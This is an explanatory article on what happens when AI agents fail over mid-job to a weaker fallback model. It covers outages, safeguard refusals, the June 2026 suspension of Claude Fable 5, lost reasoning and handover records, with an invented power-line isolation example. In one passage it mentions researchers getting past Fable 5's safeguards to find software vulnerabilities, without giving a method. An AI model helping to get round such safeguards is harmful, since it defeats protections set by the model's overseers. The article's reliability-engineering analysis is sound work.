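# Switching to a Weaker Fallback Model Mid-Operation in Critical AI Agent Systems

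## What happens when a weaker model takes over partway through a job

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or machine controls. Developers build and test most agents around one model, the primary model. If the primary becomes unavailable during a job, some systems automatically switch to a fallback model, which is often less capable and continues from where the primary stopped. Whatever stopped the primary is called the cut-off. The automatic switch is called failover, a long-standing computing term for moving from a broken component to its backup.

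Failover is routine for databases and web servers because the backup does the same thing as the original. McDonald points out in *LLM failover is not cloud failover* that a backup database accepts the same query language. A replacement language model may answer in a different format, call different tools, or refuse a request the first model would have accepted. The software around it can then break, even if the new model is good by any general measure.

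### What a half-finished job consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, and keeps nothing between calls. The rest of the agent is mostly the harness, ordinary software that gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. In a typical cycle, the harness sends the model its instructions and the record of the job so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back.

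The harness sends the record with every call, so changing models is technically easy. It can send its next call to a different model. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a service designed so that its parts can fail separately. The service stores a log of all events outside the harness and gives the model a separate workspace for running code and editing files. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

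The event log holds only part of what the primary was working with. Current models reason at length before they act, and that reasoning can hold much of the plan, including why the model chose a route, what it ruled out and what it meant to check later. Developers never see Claude's raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the service returns an encrypted copy, which the harness sends back on the next call so that the model can continue from it. Only certain models can read a given copy. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read each other's, but no other model can read theirs, so switching to any other model drops the reasoning from earlier turns. Switching to a stronger model can lose less. On Anthropic's own service, Claude Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of the weaker Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's, so the reasoning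 is lost when the weaker model takes over.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI withholds some of its models' reasoning. *AgentBaton* (2026), a study of handovers between more and less capable models, found that the best way to pass on a job depended partly on which model had started it. The study tentatively suggests this is because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does not expose its full reasoning, whereas two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, do.

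A handover of a half-finished job can thus include at most the record from before the switch (the prefix), whatever reasoning the next model can read, and the files or equipment as they stand. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a study in which one coding agent continues another's job, compares several kinds of handover. In one, the second model receives the whole record word for word, with no message about the change of model. In another, it receives only its standing instructions, the original task, a fixed continuation message and the working files.

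An agent that takes over a job with only the files to go on can misjudge how much has been done. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of an Anthropic post, lists a failure in which an agent starts a new session with no memory of the last one, finds existing progress, and wrongly declares the entire project finished. This can happen without a change of model, and a weaker model reading the same half-built work could make the mistake at least as easily.

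### Causes of a cut-off

Agents lose their primary model in several ways:

- An outage. The provider's servers fail and requests come back with errors. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives code 500 for an internal fault and 504 for a request that timed out, and warns that an error can arrive after a response has begun. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026) is the record of one short incident, on 25 February 2026, which the company marked as resolved 31 minutes after its first notice.
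- Overload. The service is running but has too much traffic, which Anthropic signals with code 529. Its official client software retries twice by default, with growing pauses, so a brief overload may pass without any switch. A customer can also hit its own rate or spending limit, and the job stops just the same.
- A safeguard refusal. Several Claude models include classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request as dangerous. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can come before any output or partway through it, and that harmless work can trigger one.
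- A legal order, as when a US government directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all customers on the day the directive arrived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- Retirement. Providers withdraw old models, after which requests to them fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

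Of these, only retirement reliably comes with a warning. Developers can use the notice to test a replacement and let running jobs finish, so a retirement should interrupt a job only if they miss the notice. The others can happen between any two steps or in the middle of one.

Unlike other causes of a model switch, a refusal is triggered by the content of the job. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. An agent can therefore lose its primary model by opening the wrong document, even if no user typed anything suspicious. According to Anthropic's documentation, its automatic fallback retries a request on another model only after a classifier has declined it. Overload and server errors go back to the customer, who has to arrange failover separately. Anthropic's *Fallback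 credit* lists only two permitted fallbacks for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### What can change at the switch

Even if the fallback is available and has received the record, three things can go wrong, and each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

A switch can cause a behavioural discontinuity, a change in what the system does that the task did not call for. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which one model wrote the early turns of a conversation and another wrote the last. On a test where instructions about format and wording accumulate over three turns, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of following every instruction was 7.6 percentage points lower when GPT-5-nano had written the first two turns than when Haiku had. Some of that drop may come from GPT-5-nano's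 early mistakes, since the score covers the accumulated instructions. A switch can also improve performance. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better after turns by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own.

A specification gap is a requirement that the primary model meets without being told to, but that the fallback may not meet. Harnesses have many of these gaps because engineers write them around the habits of particular models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of how much text it could read at once, and added resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the resets were no longer needed. A team that builds its harness around Opus 4.5 therefore has no reason to include resets, and if Sonnet 4.5 takes over, nothing in the harness prevents it from wrapping up too early.

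Two systems have correlated failures when they fail on the same tasks more often than chance would predict. Suppose a primary model fails on 5 tasks in 100 and its fallback fails on 20. If the failures were unrelated, both models would fail on about 1 task in 100 (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). If the fallback fails on every task the primary fails on, both fail on 5 in 100. Correlation matters at a handover because the fallback inherits the primary's earlier work, including its mistakes, and is likely to have trouble noticing a mistake it would have made too.

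Failure correlation is easy to confuse with common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the primary and its backup regardless of the task. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, reproduces Anthropic's notices of simultaneous errors on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models. The problems lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes. A customer whose primary and fallback were both Anthropic models could have seen both fail at once.

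### Stopping safely or carrying on

Whether a weak fallback is better than none depends mainly on what happens if the system stops. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. *Newsletter 04/2020* (2020), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS/EAS, describes how car electronics could for a long time reach a safe state by switching off, because the driver kept control through mechanical or hydraulic linkages. An aircraft in flight doesn't have that option, because its control surfaces have to keep working even if the electronics fail. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by going to a safe state, and fail-operational if it has to keep running.

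Self-driving cars fall in between. *Fail-operational strategies* (Schorn, 2021) requires certain systems to keep working for a limited time after a single failure, long enough to hand control to a human driver or steer the vehicle into a safe state. A backup that can park the car is therefore enough, even if it can't finish the journey.

Suppose stopping does harm *D*, and a fallback that carries on has probability *p* of causing harm *H*. As a rough rule that ignores other effects, the fallback should carry on only when *p* × *H* is less than *D*. For an aircraft in the air, stopping is about as bad as the worst error, so *D* is close to *H* and almost any working fallback is better than none. For an agent halfway through reorganising a company's files, *D* may be a few hours' delay and *H* the loss of the files, so even a fairly reliable fallback should wait. In practice, *p* is hard to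 estimate because developers usually measure how well a fallback does whole jobs of its own, not how well it finishes a job another model started.

McDonald gives product teams three options: accept the downtime, keep a full second path in regular use, or build a degraded mode, a defined way of operating with fewer functions or tighter limits. McDonald favours the degraded mode, with a deliberately simpler backup that passes doubtful cases to a person.

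### An invented example: isolating a power line

A hypothetical electricity company lets an agent direct the isolation of a line before a repair. The agent operates remote switches and sends instructions to a field crew. The order of the steps follows the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

1. Record the crew leader's request to cut power to a section of line.
2. List every source that could feed the section, including any that could feed it backwards from the far end.
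3. Open the switch at the substation end.
4. Open the switch at the far end.
5. Have the crew lock both switches open and tag them.
6. Disable and tag the automatic and remote controls that could close a switch again.
7. Tell the crew leader that these steps are complete, which gives the crew its clearance.
8. Have the crew test the line for voltage.
9. Have the crew attach one end of an earthing cable to the ground.
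10. Have the crew attach the other end to the line with an insulated tool.
11. Check that the earthing protects everyone at the place of work.
12. Record the line as dead and tell the crew to start the repair.

The primary model is cut off after completing step 7. The last entry in the log is a clearance, which is not permission to touch the line, though it looks that way to a reader who does not know the trade. Under OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, the crew must treat the line as live until they have met every requirement. Open switches are not enough, because someone can re-energise the line by accident, and it can also carry induced voltage. Earthing (grounding, in American usage) protects the crew in both cases.

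So the fallback first needs to be given the rule. A capable primary might have applied it from general knowledge even though it wasn't in the instructions, which would be the most dangerous kind of specification gap.

It also needs to establish where the job stands, which may not be clear from the log. If the cut-off came just after the primary sent the step 7 message, the crew leader's reply may be missing. The fallback should take a minute to ask again, because someone could die if it assumes that the crew has gone ahead with the voltage test.

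The fallback may also be missing what the primary had worked out but not written down. For example, two lines might run side by side at the site, the crew leader's last message might not have made clear which one the crew was standing under, and the primary might have planned to have someone read back the number on the pole before the test. If that plan existed only in the primary's reasoning, a fallback that cannot read the reasoning will go straight to step 8.

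The primary may also have made a mistake, such as missing a source of power at step 2. A fallback prone to the same mistake would accept the list as complete. The voltage test is valuable here because the detector doesn't share either model's errors. It would miss a standby generator that starts ten minutes later, but the earthing protects against that.

Finally, the people involved need to know who is in charge. When responsibility for a clearance passes from one worker to another, OSHA requires the outgoing worker, or a supervisor in an emergency, to tell the system operator and the crew. The rule covers human workers, and no equivalent applies to the agent. In the full-record arrangement of *The Handoff Tax*, even the incoming model is not told about the change.

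This job does have a safe state, in which the switches stay locked open and the crew stays off the line, though customers go without power for longer. The crew already holds a clearance, so the agent can't reach that state by going silent. Someone or something has to tell the crew to treat the line as live and wait. The harness could do that by sending a fixed text, without a model. If the line supplies a hospital whose generator has fuel for four hours, the company has that long to find a person or a model that can finish the remaining steps.

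## Recorded cut-offs of AI models in 2026

In June 2026, everyone who had built an agent around Claude Fable 5 lost access to it on the same evening. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general users, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

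### The evening of 12 June

The US government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it removed both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

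The removal took several hours. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces a status notice that Anthropic posted at 8:50 pm. Willison reported still having access through Anthropic's apps at 9:01 pm in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, which got a reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm. Someone watching the status page could have had about an hour to bring a job to a good stopping point, but an agent would have had no warning unless its harness was also checking the page.

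The error had code 404, which means the requested item doesn't exist. A harness set to fail over only on the codes for overload or a server fault would not have switched to another model. The error message included advice to use Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, but the advice was written as a sentence for a person to read.

9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* quotes Claude's official X account on what would happen to work in progress. In Anthropic's own products, existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error, and new sessions would run on the user's default model or Opus 4.8. Requests from developers' software would fail until the developers chose another model. Anthropic therefore stopped half-finished jobs instead of passing them to a substitute, and left users to decide how to resume them.

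A separate fault also interrupted work for users of the code editor Cursor. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a support reply tentatively attributes the fault to the formatting of Fable 5's reasoning steps. Once the error occurred, no later turn in that conversation worked. The reply recommended starting a new conversation and, if that failed, changing models.

### Platforms that stopped and platforms that switched

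Companies that offered Fable 5 inside their own products handled the suspension differently. On the software development platform GitLab, anyone who selected the model in the agent chat got an error. *Duo* (2026), GitLab's incident record, describes sustained high error rates in the services behind its chat and agents. GitLab fixed this by removing Fable 5 from those services. It did not switch users to another model, so they had to select one by hand. Requests through the web host Netlify also failed, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

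Notion, which makes software for shared documents, rerouted some of its agents. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) contains the notice, posted about an hour after Willison's script failed. Fable 5 became unavailable in users' personal agents, while "Custom Agents" that had it enabled would use Opus 4.8. Notion closed the incident on 1 July with a one-line message that it was resolved, so it is unclear whether Notion moved those agents back to Fable 5.

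*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 became unavailable, Cosmic, a company whose software manages website content, automatically moved every agent and workflow that used it to Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, these agents and workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 unless their owners switched them back.

Spiro, who was writing for the vendor, claimed "zero downtime", which means that the agents kept running but doesn't cover the quality of their work. Even at Cosmic, few jobs may have changed models partway through, because its agents run on a schedule and, according to Spiro, a disrupted run logs a failure and skips that cycle. Opus 4.8 would then have started with the next run instead of finishing the disrupted one.

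The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised more caution. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that companies check their validation procedures, promises to customers and industry rules before they reroute work, and that they record when access ended and which substitute took over. An automatic switch leaves no time for these checks, so a company that wants automatic switching has to do them when it chooses the fallback.

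### The return on 1 July

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to other companies' clouds later.

Returning to Claude Fable 5 required a second switch, and the system had changed in the meantime. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) describes the model as unchanged but with updated safety classifiers. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests now went to Opus 4.8.

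Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July versions on the company's own tests. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the July version succeeded on the first attempt in 54.8% of tasks, about 10 points lower than in June. Almost all the loss was in tasks that require diagnosing a fault from the records of a running system, where the rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On integration tasks, it fell by only 2 points. Scores on a separate test of professional-services work barely changed, at 43.3% against 43.6%.

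Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier, and the pattern fits Anthropic's warning about debugging. But the scores are for the whole system, so they can't distinguish tasks that Opus 4.8 was too weak to do from those it could have done if it had started them itself. Either way, a team that had tested a fault-finding agent in June could not rely on its June results in July, even though the model had the same name.

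### Switches triggered by safeguards

Safeguards cause model switches every day. According to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without switching to a fallback model. A company with typical work and 1,000 sessions a day could therefore have seen a switch in up to 50 of them.

How often a model falls back depends heavily on the subject, and few companies have a typical mix of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on 2% of tasks in its benchmark of practical office and professional work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a rate of about 8% on Artificial Analysis's broader index, with most of the switches on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology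 and cybersecurity questions.

The fallback model barely affected Fable 5's overall score from Vals AI, which was 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 74.92% when each refusal counted as a failure. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result from 93.18% to 55.56%. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily overlook how much of a biology laboratory agent's work the fallback model would do.

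Many of these switches are false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one is less likely to get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

One false positive can affect the rest of a job. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation in its apps stays on the Opus model after a switch until the user changes it back. Even then, the text that triggered the classifier may still be in the conversation and can trigger it again. If nobody is watching an agent, a harmless file that triggers the classifier could leave the weaker model working for hours.

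### The dispute over invisible safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard, not visible to users, for requests about developing the most advanced language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic applied measures described in the model's technical documentation as "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. No second model took over, but the effect on a user was much like an unannounced switch to a weaker one.

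Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found the visible filters potentially frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. Lambert considered the hidden filter the damaging part. WinBuzzer quotes Dean Ball's complaint that the practice could silently damage many kinds of work, including some of Ball's own. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it, and someone testing the model could have published a misleading score. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had a different objection: the restriction gave Anthropic's own research more freedom than outsiders had.

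Anthropic reversed the decision on 11 June. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In an explanation reproduced by Willison, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing for its limits. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which had let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised, but told Fortune that users might see more false positives as a result of the change. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

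For agents doing critical work, more switches that the harness can detect are probably better than fewer that it can't. A harness can pause the job, tighten permissions or call a person only if it detects a change. It also has to check the place where switches are recorded. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded them in a separate log event and not in the text of the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026) reports that Anthropic also extended the fallback event in its toolkit for building agents to cover overload and server errors in the week of the suspension.

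### Events that also took out the backup

Opus 4.8 could stand in for Fable 5 because the June order covered only two models. A second supplier of Fable 5 would not have helped. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud service withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

In February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another article from The Batch's publisher, the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. The article does not name a replacement or give a timetable. The ban applied to the company's products in general, so a defence contractor could not have complied by switching to another Claude model.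 Because other customers kept their access, every Claude model would still have worked normally in a contractor's harness, and someone would have had to set the harness to stop using them.

Planned retirements can also remove a backup. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, three days after the suspension. A team that had kept Opus 4 as its backup for Fable 5 and missed the retirement notice would have lost both models.

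The simultaneous errors on several Claude models on 23 November had precedents earlier in the year. On 16 June, errors affected many of the models. Opus 4.8 was among the last to recover, with an average error rate of 10% (Pulsetic, *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692*, 2026). Early on 17 June, a two-hour incident affected both Opus 4.8 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (Pingoru, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8*, 2026). On 13 August, another incident affected Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 for about an hour and a half (Pulsetic, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6384*, 2026).

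An error rate of 10% matters in a long job. The client software retries a failed request twice by default, so a request fails completely only if all three attempts fail. If failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.1³ = 0.001, and an agent that makes 200 requests has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one complete failure. Errors in a real outage tend to come in clusters, so retries would probably help less than in this calculation.

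Traffic from a failed primary model can also overload its substitute, and the timing of errors on 12 June suggests this may have happened. Anthropic had just told customers to move to Opus 4.8. According to Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), that model began returning errors at 10:03 pm Eastern, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5, and recovered at 10:11 pm.

Opus 4.8 had been unreliable before anyone needed it as a substitute for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 43 minutes of errors on 6 June, three days before Fable 5's launch. IsDown (2026) lists six incidents that name Opus 4.8 in the 14 days from 29 May to 11 June, and five more in the next five days. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another on the morning of 17 June, and Anthropic opened a further incident less than three hours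 after that one ended.

Incidents became more frequent after the suspension, but the numbers are small and the notices don't include a cause. When The Next Web published *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026), Anthropic had not published an explanation for the errors that hit multiple models on 23 June. Diverted traffic may have contributed to the problems with Opus 4.8, but these records don't establish that it did. Customers who followed Anthropic's advice on 12 June moved to a model that had repeated faults over the following days.

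### How well the substitutes did the work

Nearly all of these records are about availability. A status page tracks failed requests, so if an agent changes models and then deletes the wrong file, the page shows a successful request. GitLab's error rates came down after it removed Fable 5, but they don't measure how well the models people used instead did the work. Cosmic's account doesn't cover this either, and an owner whose agent got worse on Opus 4.8 might not have connected the decline to the change of model.

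Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, comes closer to measuring the quality of the work. Its testers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, where the safeguards sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8%.

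The figures can't establish that a switched job turns out slightly better than one the weaker model does from the start, because the classifiers selected which tasks to switch. These were science questions, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. The switched group also includes tasks where Opus 4.8 may have written the entire response, so some may not have been mid-task handovers.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. The testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If all of those tasks were in the diverted group, the two pass rates would average 21.0%, but the reported combined rate is 22.0%, so the groups were probably not a simple division of the whole test. Measuring how a switch affects a job would require running the same tasks with and without one.

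## What the substitute receives, and what its instructions leave out

A developer using Claude Fable 5.2 can turn on automatic fallback with one setting in each request. If a safeguard blocks the request, Anthropic reruns it on a second model and sends back a single reply. The switch happens on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic's rules determine what the second model receives.

### Which cut-offs trigger a switch

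Only a refusal triggers the setting, so it does nothing in an outage. Monitoring that counts errors will miss refusals, because they arrive with code 200, which means success. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the refusal without trying the fallback. The setting also doesn't cover model calls that start inside a tool, such as those of a subagent (a helper to which the main agent assigns part of the job). One part of an agent can therefore continue on the fallback while another part stops.

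According to *Model Fallbacks*, OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, switches models after any error by default. These errors include outages, rate limits, moderation refusals and records too long for the model. OpenRouter accepts a setting with the same name and format as Anthropic's but applies its own rules to it. A team that redirects its code from Anthropic to OpenRouter would therefore gain failover during outages without changing that setting. However, it could no longer give each fallback its own settings, because OpenRouter rejects them.

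The software company DataRobot offers a router that switches to the next provider when the primary is unavailable or returns an error (*Configure LLM provider fallback*). A Claude refusal isn't an error, so such a router would probably treat it as a finished answer.

### What passes to the fallback

The table below shows how Anthropic's rules divide the work after a refusal partway through a reply. The last column applies them to the invented power-line job, in which an agent isolates a line so that a crew can repair it.

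| Part of the job | Does the fallback get it? | In the power-line job |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and list of tools | Yes | The isolation procedure |
| Text from earlier turns | Yes | The crew leader's request |
| Earlier tool calls and their results | Yes | The commands that opened the two switches |
| The primary's reasoning | No | The plan to check the number on the pole |
| Text from the interrupted reply | Only if the harness streams replies | Half a sentence about the next step |
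| A tool call from the interrupted reply | No | A clearance message that may already have gone out |

When a harness streams a reply, receiving it piece by piece as the model writes it, the fallback continues from the primary's unfinished text. Without streaming, Anthropic leaves out the unfinished text and the fallback starts the reply over.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the missing reasoning doesn't cause an error, and the fallback answers without it. If the job later returns to the primary, that model can again read its reasoning from earlier turns if the harness kept it, but not the reasoning from the interrupted reply, which Anthropic tells developers to remove from the record.

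According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the remarks Fable 5.2 makes between tool calls come back in the same protected form as its reasoning, whereas those of the earlier Claude Opus 5 come back as ordinary text that another model can read. If Fable 5.2 remarks between two switch commands that the crew leader's location is unclear, the fallback won't see it.

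Changing supplier, like changing model, can make the model's reasoning unusable. Fable 5.2's reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and an Amazon cloud account is separate from an Anthropic account. A team that moves a job from Anthropic to Amazon during an outage could lose the reasoning even though the model is the same.

An experiment with smaller models suggests that the loss can be large. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models series of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and switched models between tasks. The weak Qwen3.5-4B completed an average of 28.6% of the remaining tasks when it inherited the full record of a stronger model from the same family, but only 12.5% when the stronger model's reasoning was removed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the stronger model, the rate fell from 28.2% to 15.1%.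 The removed reasoning included intermediate results and checks as well as plans, so a harness that stores those separately might lose less.

### The unplanned switch back

After a refusal, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback for about an hour. This routing is best-effort, so developers have to be ready for a request to go to the primary again at any time.

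Suppose the crew spends 70 minutes testing and earthing the line. The agent's next request may go to the primary, which then has to continue the fallback's work. The primary can read its own old reasoning again, including plans it made before the crew started, some of which may be out of date.

Anthropic's client software has an option to keep a conversation on whichever model accepted the request. That is probably safer for critical work, since the team can choose when to switch back. The return can also be planned after a rate limit. If the provider gives an exact reset time, Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, doesn't use the primary model until then, according to the company's *Fallback Providers*.

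### How a clearance could go out twice

The primary might never finish step 7, telling the crew leader that the line is isolated. Anthropic's cyberattack classifier might stop it first, because disabling a substation's remote controls looks a lot like sabotage.

Suppose the harness streams replies and runs each tool call as soon as the model has written it. The primary writes the call that sends the clearance, the harness sends the message, and then the classifier stops the reply. The fallback receives a record that ends at step 6, without that call, so the obvious next action is to send the clearance. The crew leader, who may be halfway through earthing the line, gets a second message saying the steps are complete. They could take it as permission to start the repair, which should come only at step 12.

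A harness can avoid this by running tools only after a reply is complete. An outage can still leave the record incomplete, because the harness itself might fail after sending the message but before recording that it did.

It therefore also helps to make actions safe to repeat, which engineers call idempotence. "Open switch 4" is idempotent because a second command leaves the switch open. "Change the position of switch 4" isn't, because a second command would close the switch and reconnect the line if the crew hadn't locked it yet. If rewording can't make a command idempotent, the harness can attach an identifier, and the receiving equipment can ignore any command whose identifier it has already processed. The identifier should come from the job and step number, because if the harness generated a new one for each tool call, the fallback's repeated command would look new.

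People don't filter out duplicates so reliably. The harness could label a repeated message "Repeat of the 14:02 clearance. This gives no new permission."

### What to put in a handover record

A written record can replace some of the lost reasoning, but its format matters. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, turn 48 invented histories into stored memory. Each model then answered questions from its own memory and the other's. When the memory consisted of facts in fixed fields, switching to the other model's memory changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With free-text notes, the switch raised accuracy by 9.9 points for one model and lowered it by 13.3 for the other.

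Most of the notes' shortfall came from facts the writer left out or garbled. Across both directions, the average loss from inheriting notes didn't exceed the five-point threshold Goyal and Ray set in advance, so free text isn't always worse. But its effect is hard to predict and to repair afterwards. Rewriting the notes never recovered 90% of the reader's normal performance without the original history, though it did in 34 of 48 cases in one direction when the history was available. A harness should therefore fill in fixed fields and keep the full log.

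For the power-line job, the record at the cut-off might read:

- Last action: step 7, clearance message 311-7, sent at 14:02, no reply yet.
- State of the line: treat as live until steps 8 to 11 are complete.
- Switches: both open and locked, as the crew confirmed at 13:48.
- Checks still to do: someone must read back the number on the pole before the voltage test.
- Before continuing: ask the crew leader which step the crew has reached.

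Ordinary software can fill in most of this from the results of tool calls. Only the primary knows about the pole, so it has to write that check down when it plans it. Asking a model to keep a running log of its reasoning can trigger Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract its models' reasoning. There is no recommended fallback for that kind of refusal, so the job stops. Asking for a short explanation or a summary of actions is acceptable, so a field for "checks still to do" should be safer than one for "your reasoning so far".

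The harness also needs its own copy of the log. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe an option, in testing since 2 November, to store a conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the harness sends only new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and a crew can easily take longer to earth a line.

### Interface gaps: settings and messages

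Even a good record doesn't close specification gaps, which fall into three kinds: interface gaps, unstated requirements and assurance gaps.

An interface gap exists when the fallback can't accept a request written for the primary, or handles it differently. If a developer names specific fallbacks, Anthropic checks each request against all of them before running it, and rejects the request if any of the models can't support it. This is inconvenient, but the developer finds the problem in testing instead of in the middle of a job.

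Teams that write their own failover for outages don't get this check. According to LiteLLM, a library that translates requests between providers, a request that forces the model to call a tool works on Fable 5 but fails on Fable 5.1. Such a request also works on Opus 5 but fails on Fable 5.2, so a team that forces tool calls to keep Opus 5 on track during an outage might get errors when the job returns to Fable 5.2.

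Some differences between models cause no error. Fable 5.2 works at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a request that doesn't specify an effort level gets less effort when it falls back to Opus 5.5. In one configuration, a request that falls back from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 runs with reasoning turned off.

The most dangerous silent difference may be in how models handle system messages, which carry the operator's instructions and can arrive partway through a job. Some Claude models don't accept system messages mid-conversation, and Anthropic tells developers to leave these out of requests to those models. If the control room had used one to say "do not operate switch 9, a second crew is working there", and the fallback was such a model, it would not receive the warning unless the harness repeated it in another form.

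A substitute model can also return malformed replies. *Strategist* (2026) tested several ready-made agent workflows on models their designers had not tuned them for. Two common workflows, one in which a model revises its own answer and one in which several models debate, returned malformed answers on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The study's own workflows ran unchanged and beat the standard ones on 7 of 10 tests, so an agent's design can carry over well to another model.

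### Unstated requirements: prompts tuned to the primary

Developers who refine a prompt by watching one model tend to remove lines that don't change its behavior, but a different model may need those lines.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested an automated version of this trimming. It cut the examples in each prompt to the minimum that still worked on one model, then ran the short prompt on five others. The short prompts usually still worked, but one trimmed for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five.

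Other experiments also give mixed results:

- On chess puzzles, prompts tuned for one model raised another's average score in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026).
- On programming tasks, models gained 3.5 points on average from advice distilled for them and 1.3 points from advice distilled for another model, according to *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026). On two of the four kinds of task, another model's advice made them slightly worse.
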